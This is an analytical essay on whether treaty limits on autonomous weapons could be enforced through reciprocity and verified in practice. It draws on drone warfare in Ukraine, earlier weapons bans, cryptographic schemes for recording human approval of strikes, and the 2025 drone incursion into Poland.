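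A treaty could also let members drop the limit altogether towards an enemy that breaks it first or has never joined, as Britain and France reserved the right to do under the 1925 gas protocol. This is the strongest and fastest threat, because members need not give warning, respond in proportion or return to restraint afterwards. It is also the most dangerous if someone makes a mistake, since one disputed incident could end the limit for the rest of the war.

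A treaty binds only the countries that join it. If like-minded governments wrote one without Russia and the United States, Russia would not breach it by using a drone that hunted infantry, so that use alone would not justify a reprisal. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons partly avoids this problem because its protocols generally bind members only in their relations with each other. A member at war with a non-member would be free under the protocols to use the same weapons as its enemy. The mine ban binds its members whoever they are fighting, so Ukraine was bound by it in its war with Russia, which had never joined.

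The British reservation, applied to soldiers instead of civilians, is probably the best model for a treaty meant to rest on reciprocity. Members could suspend a limit towards a state that had seriously and deliberately broken it, but only after a formal warning and a decision by the government, and only until the breaches stopped. Reprisals against civilians would stay forbidden. This would preserve the threat of suspension without letting a single incident end the limit. Campaigners would have good reason to dislike it, because soldiers' protection from autonomous weapons would depend on what their own government does.

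### Enforcing the rules or evening the odds

These options rest on the idea that reprisals exist to enforce the law. In the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025), Francesco Romani of the Geneva Academy argues that this misdescribes what governments at war are doing, because they also retaliate to punish, to restore an equality that the enemy's breach upset, and to settle what the rules are. The enforcement view depends on the law being clear. When two armies read a rule differently, each may retaliate to signal which reading it rejects.

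The shackling crisis fits this description quite well, as months of retaliation narrowed it to a dispute over one exception. Limits on autonomous weapons would leave far more to argue about, since an army under pressure could interpret a phrase like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" very loosely.

In the Lieber Institute's *Enforcement, Reciprocity, and the Elusive NIAC Dimension*, the legal scholar Veronika Bílková accepts much of this as a description of what governments do, and agrees that the enforcement view was always too simple. But she objects to turning that practice into a legal principle, because the protection of war victims would then be open to "real-time bargaining between belligerents". She fears this would also blur the line between a lawful reprisal and revenge. She is most concerned about civil wars, where Romani would let both governments and armed groups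 use reprisals, while the ICRC's study says neither side may.

Romani replied in the Lieber Institute's *Concluding Thoughts* that explaining reprisals is not the same as endorsing them, and that retaliation is rarely good. He argues that if the real function of retaliation is to settle what the rules mean, better courts will not replace it, and enemies would instead need ways to discuss the rules with each other during the war.

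Whether Bílková or Romani is right may depend on the limit. Bílková's objection is strong for a ban on targeting people, which exists largely to protect the wounded and the surrendering, but much weaker for a limit on how long, or over what area, a drone may search for tanks. Two armies could bargain over those terms without risking anyone's basic protection, and Romani's advice to keep a channel open seems sensible for such limits.

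The political scientist Bryan Peeler wants to keep reciprocity but drop retaliation. In his essay for the Lieber Institute, he distinguishes the immediate exchange of restraint for restraint from two looser kinds of reciprocity. A state may obey the law because it values its standing among other law-abiding states, or because restraint brings practical benefits, such as allies, legitimacy and a stronger claim to good treatment for its own captured soldiers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, argued on these grounds that the United States should follow the Geneva Conventions even when fighting enemies who did not.

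Peeler's account helps explain why South might keep its drones away from infantry even after North had begun using its own against them, especially if South depended on foreign weapons and money. It explains less about how South could make North stop. Ukraine's experience with mines also suggests that concern for reputation is a limited restraint. Few countries at war have relied so heavily on European support, yet Ukraine suspended the mine ban, although it helped that five of its European supporters were already withdrawing from it.

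## Whether both sides would gain from limits on autonomy

The threat to drop a limit deters only a government that wants the limit to last, however a treaty words the right to retaliate. In the game between North and South, both sides were assumed to want this, since each got 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual hunting. If North prefers mutual hunting to mutual restraint, South's threat to start hunting won't deter it.

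The size of the difference matters too. Suppose each side gets 2.5 instead of 1 when both hunt, and the other payoffs stay the same. North still gains 2 by breaking the limit, but loses only 0.5 in every later round. The threat of permanent hunting now deters North only if the next round counts for at least 0.8 as much as the present one, up from 0.5. In a war with a one in ten chance of ending each month, South would have to answer within two months instead of six.

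### Why some weapons limits held

Governments have tried to limit weapons since at least the age of the crossbow, with mixed results. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the think tank CNAS, explains the results by how much states want a limit and how easily they can keep it. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible, indiscriminate or destabilising and gives no decisive advantage. They can keep it more easily when the line is clear, armies can respect it in combat, each side can see what the other is doing, and few countries have to agree. Military value matters most. The study adds that in wartime armies are restrained by "the fear of enemy reprisal" rather than by international disapproval.

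The ban on blinding lasers has held, and armies lost little by accepting it because they are still allowed to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Gas was harder to give up because it forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But once both armies use gas, they both have to fight in masks, and neither keeps much of an advantage.

Limits on submarines and on the bombing of cities collapsed. Both sets of rules allowed the weapon against some targets and not others, and militaries found the distinction impractical in war. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship before sinking it gave up its best protection. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually work better than rules about how a weapon may be used.

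They also think it hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding, whereas Morrow found stronger responses to breaches when both sides had ratified a treaty. Morrow's evidence is more systematic, but it mostly concerns how armies treat people, and the only weapon ban it covers is the one on gas.

### Four limits compared

For two armies that both build their own drones, the incentives look roughly like this:

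| Limit | Gain from breaking it first | Loss if both break it | Could the weaker side answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine decision on nuclear launch | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | Two systems that could start a nuclear war by mistake | Only if it has nuclear weapons, and it would be less safe for doing so |
| No machine selection of people | Attacks on infantry without pilots or radio links | More dead soldiers, including the wounded and surrendering | Yes, with cheap hardware and its own drones |
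| Human approval of each strike | Drones that jamming cannot stop | Jammers stop protecting either side | Yes, in the same way |
| Bounds on area and time | More targets, found further away | More strikes on civilians and on its own troops | Only as far as its drones can fly |

### Nuclear launch

A government might hand the launch decision to software because it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a response. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision in the 1980s with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. If the leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it registered nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker. Few writers want to copy it. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, cites one exception, a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin arguing that America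 needs a "dead hand".

A government would gain little by breaking this limit in secret, because a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. If North broke the limit openly and South copied it, South would only add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. Threatening to respond in kind is therefore a poor way to enforce the limit, and it is hardly needed, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. The temptation to break the limit is strongest for a country whose arsenal is small enough for a first strike to destroy.

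The existing promises of human control are easy to keep. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's November 2024 affirmation of human control covers only the decision itself, so software could still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order.

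The working paper is no more binding than that affirmation, and neither text sets out what other states may do if a state breaks the promise. Russia joined neither. Scharre and Lamberth think an enemy probably could not observe a breach anyway.

### People as targets

The rule "no machine may select a person" is nearly as simple as "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth advise governments that ban a weapon in advance to base the ban on the weapon's purpose, because governments will guess the technical details wrongly. A ban on machines targeting people follows that advice.

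A limit on autonomy would give soldiers much less than the ban on gas did. When both sides kept that ban, nobody breathed gas, but if both sides kept this limit, pilots would still hunt infantry with remotely controlled drones. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said drones already inflict about 95% of Russian casualties at the front. For a soldier in a trench, mutual restraint and mutual use may not feel very different, which is the case where both sides hunting is worth 2.5.

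The difference would be larger if a shortage of pilots limits the number of attacks, because software would then allow many more. It would also be larger if the software is bad at recognising soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC pointed out in March 2026 that a person's protection can change rapidly just before a strike.

The two sides may also want different things. In Kramer (2026), *Enter the killer robots*, Fedorov explained his plan to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, faster than Russia could recruit. Ukraine, outnumbered and mostly defending, could reasonably prefer that both sides use software to hunt infantry. Russia should gain more from restraint because its infantry does most of the attacking, but it has opposed new prohibitions in Geneva. It may expect its own drones to do well, or not value its infantry enough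 for the threat to matter.

Fedorov's aides said in the spring of 2026 that Ukraine's AI mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. The ministry was also opening a library of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos to companies from allied countries for training models. Some of the videos show how people run or hide as a drone closes in.

### Approval for each strike

Jamming is the main reason to break the rule that a person must approve every strike. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Russia and Ukraine were producing several million drones a year, and jammers were cutting the link between drones and pilots all along the front. A drone can still reach its target if it locks onto the target's image and keeps flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. One Ukrainian pilot, who had hit what appeared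 to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, said there was "absolutely no way" to do it without this guidance. Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and Russia used the technology too.

Ukraine began fitting AI guidance to short-range explosive drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold within one year and that more than 70 AI systems were in service. The ministry also tested drones from seven companies, six of which passed. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

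None of this breaks the approval rule as long as a person picks the vehicle before the link fails, and the ministry insists that a human still decides on each strike. The rule becomes a disadvantage when jamming reaches so far that the pilot never sees the target. At short range, pilots can avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, but a cable is no use to a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres. In the three months to September 2026, Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, loitering munitions with at least that range, at targets inside Russia. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but did not say how many of the targets a person had approved.

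In the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, a small Russian Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station, and Ukrainian investigators believe that it then picked the exact target itself, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The investigators found no antenna, but they did find an Nvidia minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars. They also read the code, which listed the types of target that the software could recognise.

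Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) had already reported mass use three days before the strike. The evidence comes almost entirely from Ukrainian officials, though reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The strongest evidence is the missing antenna, because no pilot can choose a target for a drone that cannot receive a signal.

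The parts are cheap enough that the weaker side could easily answer a breach. But mutual restraint may not be worth much to either army. If both drop the approval rule, jammers no longer protect either, and the army that relied on them more is worse off. The other army is probably better off, so threatening to drop the rule would not deter it. Drones that need no pilot would also spare pilots, who have become prime targets.

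Air defence is a partial exception. Ukraine has tested an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of destroying a Russian Shahed attack drone but leaves the operator to select the target, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*. A Shahed is slow enough to give the operator time to do this, but a rule requiring human approval would still need an exception for the guns that defend ships against missiles.

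### Bounds on area and time

Armies have a selfish reason to limit an autonomous weapon to a small area and a short time, because one that wanders may attack their own troops. The ICRC wrote in April 2026 that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under human supervision. It also wrote that armies are loosening these constraints.

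An army can gain by breaking a limit on how long a self-targeting drone may search, since a drone that searches for two hours will find targets that a drone with ten minutes will miss. Limits of this type, which allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, also have the worst record. If two armies agree on thirty minutes, the one that allows forty gains a little each time, and neither can easily say when the agreement has ended. A geographic limit would work better, because two armies that agreed to send no self-targeting drones beyond a certain river would at least know what counted as a breach.

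The weaker side could retaliate only within its drones' range. That isn't a problem for Ukraine, but an army with only short-range drones would be in something like Ethiopia's position in 1935, unable to hit back at the enemy's rear.

A limit on the search area would not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia. The drone's operators had sent it to a single petrol station, so it chose its target from within a tiny area. The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would have ruled out the propane tanks.

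### Signs of a tacit limit in Ukraine

Enemies sometimes show restraint without any agreement. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the United States and the Soviet Union did so with anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. The war in Ukraine might seem similar, since a person still chooses the target in most drone strikes that use AI.

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous attacks but that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. There have been exceptions. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters with no link to any pilot had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut, and that drones sent afterwards to inspect the site found a truck and a couple of soldiers hit. He told *New Scientist* that "everything it sees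 will be killed", and he would "love to operate without that restriction", according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered terminator drones made first killings without human control*. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a self-targeting drone in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

These accounts contain no sign that either government has made its restraint depend on the other's. Ukraine's rule looks like its own policy, and it did not stop Russia from testing self-targeting drones on petrol stations. The simplest explanation for the remaining restraint is that the software is not good enough yet, as people in the industry told Reuters in 2025, but it is improving. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can now find, select and hit a target with no operator (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).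 President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Is autonomy too useful to give up?

Fedorov calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", says that countries that have them will be protected, and thinks the shift to them has gone too far to reverse. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian drone-software company The Fourth Law, gave LB.ua an interview headlined *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026). Both men have an interest in the answer, but research by two lawyers with no commercial interest in drones partly supports them. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately studied past weapons limits, and both found that effective weapons are the hardest to restrict. Watts adds that armies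 resist giving up weapons they have already deployed widely.

Ukrainian companies make guidance software separately from the drones so that it can be used in many types of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A limit would therefore need the cooperation of many states, and of armed groups that buy the same parts.

The other position is that narrow limits could suit all the major powers. Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but see a chance for limits on particular uses. Sauer accepts that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. According to FES's *Code and Conflict*, legal rules would reduce the risks even if some states stayed out. Major powers also have a selfish reason to want limits, because cheap drones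 that hunt people help weaker enemies most. Strong states have often tried to suppress weapons that threatened their position, though Watts found that they seldom succeeded.

Crootof has also argued that the ban on blinding lasers, which the ICRC holds up as a model, is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The argument that autonomy is too useful to limit is strong against a rule that a person must approve every strike, at least at long range under heavy jamming. It has almost no force on nuclear launch, where autonomy is barely useful. It is weaker than Fedorov suggests against a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, because armies could still use self-guiding drones against tanks, trucks and radars, much as the ban on blinding lasers still allows dazzlers. The Ukrainian ministry's own test concerned armoured vehicles, which such a ban would not cover.

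How much each side would give up under such a ban depends on how it treats soldiers riding something other than an armoured vehicle. The guidance system that the Ukrainian pilot described to Reuters had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If a motorcycle counts as a vehicle, a drone may attack it with a soldier on the seat, and the ban protects infantry only on foot. If it does not, the ban rules out targets that both armies already attack every day, and each side has a reason to break it.

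## How a breach could be detected and attributed

The threat to drop a limit works only if each army can tell when the other has broken it. If one of North's drones kills a soldier, South can usually tell that a drone did it and which side sent it. South cannot see whether a pilot or software chose the soldier, because the same aircraft can work either way. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in their study for CNAS that the sensors on a self-guiding vehicle may be visible but the algorithm behind them is not. In some drones autonomy is a setting, so a drone could obey a limit and break it on the same day.

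Gas poses nearly the opposite problem. Soldiers can usually tell from their eyes and lungs that someone has used it, and a laboratory can confirm it from the soil. At Illinka, establishing who had dropped the grenade was the hard part and took more than two years. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all need special materials and equipment. Inspectors can look for those in peacetime, whereas hobbyists have built paintball turrets at home that aim and fire by themselves.

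In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. The dispute was about the drone's settings, which its remains may not show.

Ten self-targeting quadcopters attacked Russian soldiers near Bakhmut around the middle of 2024. The public heard of it only in June 2026, when a drone maker talked about it at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the attack. Any Russian survivors would have had little reason to think it differed from the others they faced every day.

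### What the victim can collect

Captured drones are probably the best evidence South can get, and armies that use millions of drones also lose millions. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, says investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from them. A drone's parts can also show how it was controlled. If it has no means of receiving a signal, nobody was steering it when it struck. If it has no processor capable of running recognition software, it probably did not find its own target.

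A recovered drone's hardware may not show whether the drone chose its own target. A drone with an AI chip may use it only to keep tracking a target that the pilot picked, and a drone with a working receiver may have been flying on its own. Even a drone without a receiver may have been sent to a target that a person chose before launch, like a missile fired at fixed coordinates. The Zaporizhzhia case was persuasive because the missing antenna, the minicomputer and the readable code all supported the same conclusion. An army expecting that kind of scrutiny could encrypt the code, make the drone destroy itself, or put a cheap receiver in every drone, whether or not anyone used it.

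Radio silence is weaker evidence. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that flying without a constant link to a pilot has become fairly common in Ukraine. A drone that keeps coming through heavy jamming may have locked onto a target its pilot chose, or it may be trailing a fibre-optic cable or following a programmed route. It would be stronger evidence if the drone turned to chase a truck that came into view after the link failed. To use that as proof, South would need a recording of the flight and a good idea of when its jammers cut the signal.

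Reaction speed and numbers can also reveal that software is controlling weapons. Kallenborn suggests that sensors might detect weapons reacting faster than any human could, and that a few hundred drones adapting together to events are unlikely to have a pilot each. Drones on preprogrammed routes can look similar, so adaptation is better evidence than numbers. An army could hide its software's speed by adding a delay. The delay would be a serious handicap in a duel between air defences, but it would matter little over a trench, where armies want autonomy mainly to beat jamming. Fast reactions are therefore easiest to detect in weapons such as ships' guns, which most proposals would allow anyway.

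The pattern of targets is little help in detecting a breach of a ban on machines selecting people, because human pilots also routinely attack infantry. It is more useful for detecting breaches of the limits on target types, area, duration and scale that the ICRC supports, since South can at least see what a drone hit and where. But if the two armies have agreed to send no self-targeting drones across a river, South still has to show that a drone that crossed was self-targeting.

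To get around this, Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something visible instead. States worried about swarms of small drones that kill people could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban has no prospect of being adopted on the front between Russia and Ukraine, because both would have to give up the weapon that causes most of their enemy's casualties. It might suit a border zone, or countries that do not yet depend on such drones.

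Intercepted orders are the only evidence of this sort that bears directly on what North's commanders intended. But South may not want to publish them, because that would show North which of its communications South can read. South could then be certain of a breach but unable to convince anyone else.

A large programme leaves other traces, such as training courses, manuals and tests. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need so much testing that a government could hardly hide it. Ten quadcopters evidently did not need that much. Russia's drones in Zaporizhzhia fit the prediction better, as Ukrainian reports of mass use appeared within about two months of the first alleged tests. Official policy alone is a poor guide, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids the sort of attack the drone maker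 described.

The most useful evidence would be the pilot's records, which show whether anyone ordered the strike. North holds these records, and a drone that flies without a link leaves few of them. If North cannot produce a record, it may have broken the limit or lost the file.

### Sealing the record of a human decision

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a remedy in 2013. They started from the view that nobody can verify that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous option, so inspectors should check afterwards that a person ordered each attack. Their scheme works like this:

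1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the system calculates a hash of that record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. The army keeps the record. A device called a "glass box", because its design is public, stores the hash and the time.
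4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the moment the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. If someone questions a strike, the army hands over the record and the inspectors calculate the hash again.

If the two hashes match, the army has not changed the record since the attack. If the console's timestamp is earlier than the weapon's, the order came before the shot. A console hash stored on the weapon shows that the two were in contact. The hashes would reveal nothing about tactics, even if a spy stole all of them.

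The scheme would also make breaches easier to detect, an advantage its designers do not stress. Every remotely operated weapon would have to carry a registered glass box, so a captured drone without one would itself be evidence of a breach, even if nobody examined its software.

Records are less good at showing what the operator was thinking. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Proving that the person considered the command first is even harder, and an operator who approves everything the software suggests would produce flawless records. Those records would satisfy a rule that someone must approve each strike, but hardly one that requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

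Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updated the scheme and added ways to choose which strikes to examine. Inspectors could pick them at random or respond to suspicions, for example when a swarm had split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. In the updated scheme, a drone that blows itself up in the attack would send its data to the control station just before impact, and the station would calculate both hashes.

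That fix relies on a working link, and jamming is widespread at the front in Ukraine. If the pilot locked onto a tank before losing contact, the station could record that choice, but not whether the drone later switched targets. The scheme is therefore weakest under heavy jamming, which is also when armies are most tempted to let the software choose. Altmann himself says someone still has to work out rules for self-destroying weapons and study ways of cheating.

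Delay is another weakness if the records are meant to support a threat of retaliation. Altmann would have inspectors wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. In the earlier example of a war with a one in ten chance of ending each month, the next round counts for about 0.28 as much as the present one if South can respond only after a year. That is below the 0.5 that even the threat of permanent hunting needed. Records that arrive so late could still help a court or justify sanctions.

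Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record remote-control attacks and the software exists. This is more plausible for large drones flown from a base than for several million small drones a year.

### Newer proposals

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is one of the few papers to consider drones. It proposes tamper-resistant hardware that could prove an AI chip is following agreed rules, and suggests that armies might one day build it into weapons. If the hardware could only report, either side could switch off the checks at any moment and break its promise. The arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew. Verification and reciprocity would then depend on each other. The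 paper calls the idea "still quite speculative".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale AI, but acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The Zaporizhzhia drone, with its cheap minicomputer, is an example. Scharre and Lamberth considered restricting specialised chips, which would work only if a few suppliers controlled them and the forbidden weapon needed them. Neither condition looks likely to hold for drones that hunt people.

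Work on nuclear weapons has moved toward Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let states track warheads without revealing secrets about them. There are far fewer warheads than drones, and governments already keep close track of their warheads.

In Geneva, the chair's text of September 2026 included provisions to make autonomous weapons traceable and explainable, which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep. Traceability would help a government investigate its own forces, but it would not help an enemy much unless some outside body could see the results.

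### Why militaries resist

An inspector who reads a weapon's software may also learn how to defeat it. Live monitoring of attacks would be worse, because an enemy who got into the system could follow the battle. Inspections would also achieve little, since a government could upload a new version of the software as soon as the inspectors had left. Scharre and Lamberth think continuous monitoring or functions built into the hardware might one day solve this, but regard inspections as a weak tool until then.

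The sealed records resolve most of the objections about secrecy, so Altmann concludes that the main obstacle is political will. He notes that governments have sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to avoid opposing it openly. Another reason for reluctance, which he does not discuss, is that a video of every strike, with the names of the operator and the commander, would be useful evidence of war crimes unrelated to autonomy.

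States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no verification. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. But those weapons leave distinctive injuries, whereas an injury from a drone strike doesn't show who or what aimed the drone.

Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries could lose everything if cheating went undetected and had no other way to learn of it. Nuclear rivals fit both conditions well. Adversaries using autonomous drones against infantry would also have no other way to learn of cheating, but it is doubtful that they could lose everything from it. Human-piloted drones already kill so many soldiers that a government might survive a good deal of cheating without noticing a difference.

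### Sensors on ceasefire lines

Sensors have long helped to monitor ceasefires. After Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their forces in 1975, American civilians monitored two passes in the Sinai desert with vibration, sound and heat sensors. When a sensor went off, someone looked for the cause. This method suited the agreement because almost any unauthorized movement there was a violation.

The task was harder in eastern Ukraine, where monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe worked from 2014 to 2022. They used cameras, drones and their own eyes and ears to log explosions and gunfire and to look for heavy weapons where the agreements banned them. In some years they recorded hundreds of thousands of violations. They could count only what they saw or heard, so a new camera could raise the total without any change in the fighting. The monitors could often tell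 which way a shell had flown, but their job was to report facts, and they generally did not assign blame.

Sensors like these could help detect breaches of a limit on autonomy if entering an area were itself the breach, as with a ban on all armed drones in a border strip. They would be of little use for checking a rule about whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

### An accident, a hacker or an order

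Even if South proves that software selected one of its soldiers as a target, North's government may not have intended it. The software may have mistaken a motorcycle for an armoured vehicle, or a fault may have wiped its list of permitted targets. A hacker may have changed the list, or a platoon may have done so without permission. The order may also have come from the capital. South would see a drone flying at a soldier in every case.

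The target list inside a captured drone would help narrow down the cause of a breach. If the list includes people, the drone probably did not just mistake a person for a permitted target. If only one unit's drones have that list, the change was probably local, while the same list in wrecks from the whole front would suggest an order from headquarters. Collecting enough wrecks takes time, and soldiers would be dying meanwhile. A hack is the hardest cause to rule out, because an intruder can leave the same settings as a commander would, and a government that gave the order can always blame an intruder.

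International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when a unit disobeys orders. South can therefore demand compensation without finding an order for the breach. It has more reason to want evidence of an order before it retaliates, as the Allies did when they chose not to retaliate for the smoke attacks on Guadalcanal.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, drones began crossing into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. The case shows how long the question of intent can stay open even when there is plenty of wreckage, although the drones broke no limit on autonomy and most were decoys. An early Polish count was 21 drones. More than a year later, Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) put the number above 30.

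Governments immediately gave conflicting accounts of why Russian drones had entered Poland. Russia denied sending them there deliberately, and Russian disinformation channels blamed Ukraine while the drones were still in the air, according to *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, 2025). Belarus said its forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland. On 12 September the Polish, Lithuanian and Ukrainian foreign ministers called the incursion a "deliberate and coordinated strike". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the same day that it was reckless whatever Russia had intended, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

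Reports on whether the drones were armed also changed. Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) reported on 11 September that none of the drones found in the Lublin region carried explosives. In November a Polish general said that several of the drones that crossed the border had carried explosives, according to United24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025). Both statements may be true, because the first covered only one region. By March 2026 investigators had debris from 24 places and were still waiting for expert reports on how many drones had been armed, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026).

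In October 2026 military prosecutors in Lublin closed their investigation into the previous year's drone incursion into Poland because they could not identify a perpetrator. According to PCH24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026), they had traced the launches to mobile platforms in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied Ukraine, and found that some of the drones had passed over Belarus. They could not find out who had steered the drones or ordered them into Poland. Most of the file is secret, including the reasons for closing the case.

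Some of the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 contained Polish SIM cards. Investigators have not disclosed whether the cards were stolen or bought illegally, according to h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026). A Polish card suggests that somebody expected the drone to come within reach of a Polish phone network, either on a planned flight into Poland or on a flight over western Ukraine close to the border.

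The launch sites leave little doubt that the drones were Russian. The incursion seems more likely to have been deliberate than accidental, given the number of drones and how far they flew, with some coming down nearly 300 kilometres inside Poland. However, jamming or a shared navigation fault can send many drones off course at once. The closed case is not evidence of an accident, because the prosecutors were looking for a person to charge. A government can reasonably hold another state responsible without knowing which officer gave the order.

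NATO responded without waiting to learn whether Russia had planned the incursion. From 13 September it ran a new mission, Eastern Sentry, to strengthen its eastern defences, which made sense either way. Retaliation against Russia would have needed stronger evidence, and at least one early finding was wrong. Officials first blamed explosives from a drone for wrecking part of a house in the village of Wyryki, but prosecutors later established that a missile from an allied or Polish fighter had hit it. The fighter was an F-35 according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026), and an F-16 according to PCH24.pl. A response in kind for the house would have punished Russia for a missile fired by its opponents.

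## What errors do to enforcement by reciprocity

An army that judges breaches from wrecks, jamming records and eyewitness accounts will sometimes make mistakes. A false alarm is a report of a breach that did not happen, or an accident mistaken for a deliberate breach. A missed breach is a real one that nobody detects. Both weaken the threat of a response in kind, and false alarms can start a feud between two governments that each want to keep the limit.

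### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose North's drones carry out 1,000 attacks a day and one of them breaks the limit. South's detection system flags 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other attacks. South therefore gets about 10 false alarms a day and at most one real one, so an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real.

Although the system judges 99% of all attacks correctly, most of its alarms are false. Attacks that respect the limit far outnumber breaches, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the breaches do.

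The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often North breaks the limit. If North broke it in 100 of every 1,000 attacks, South would get 95 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be true. With the same equipment, South's alarms therefore become less reliable as North complies more. If North broke the limit in only one of every 1,000 attacks, South would have to cut its false alarm rate to about one in 1,000 for half its alarms to be true.

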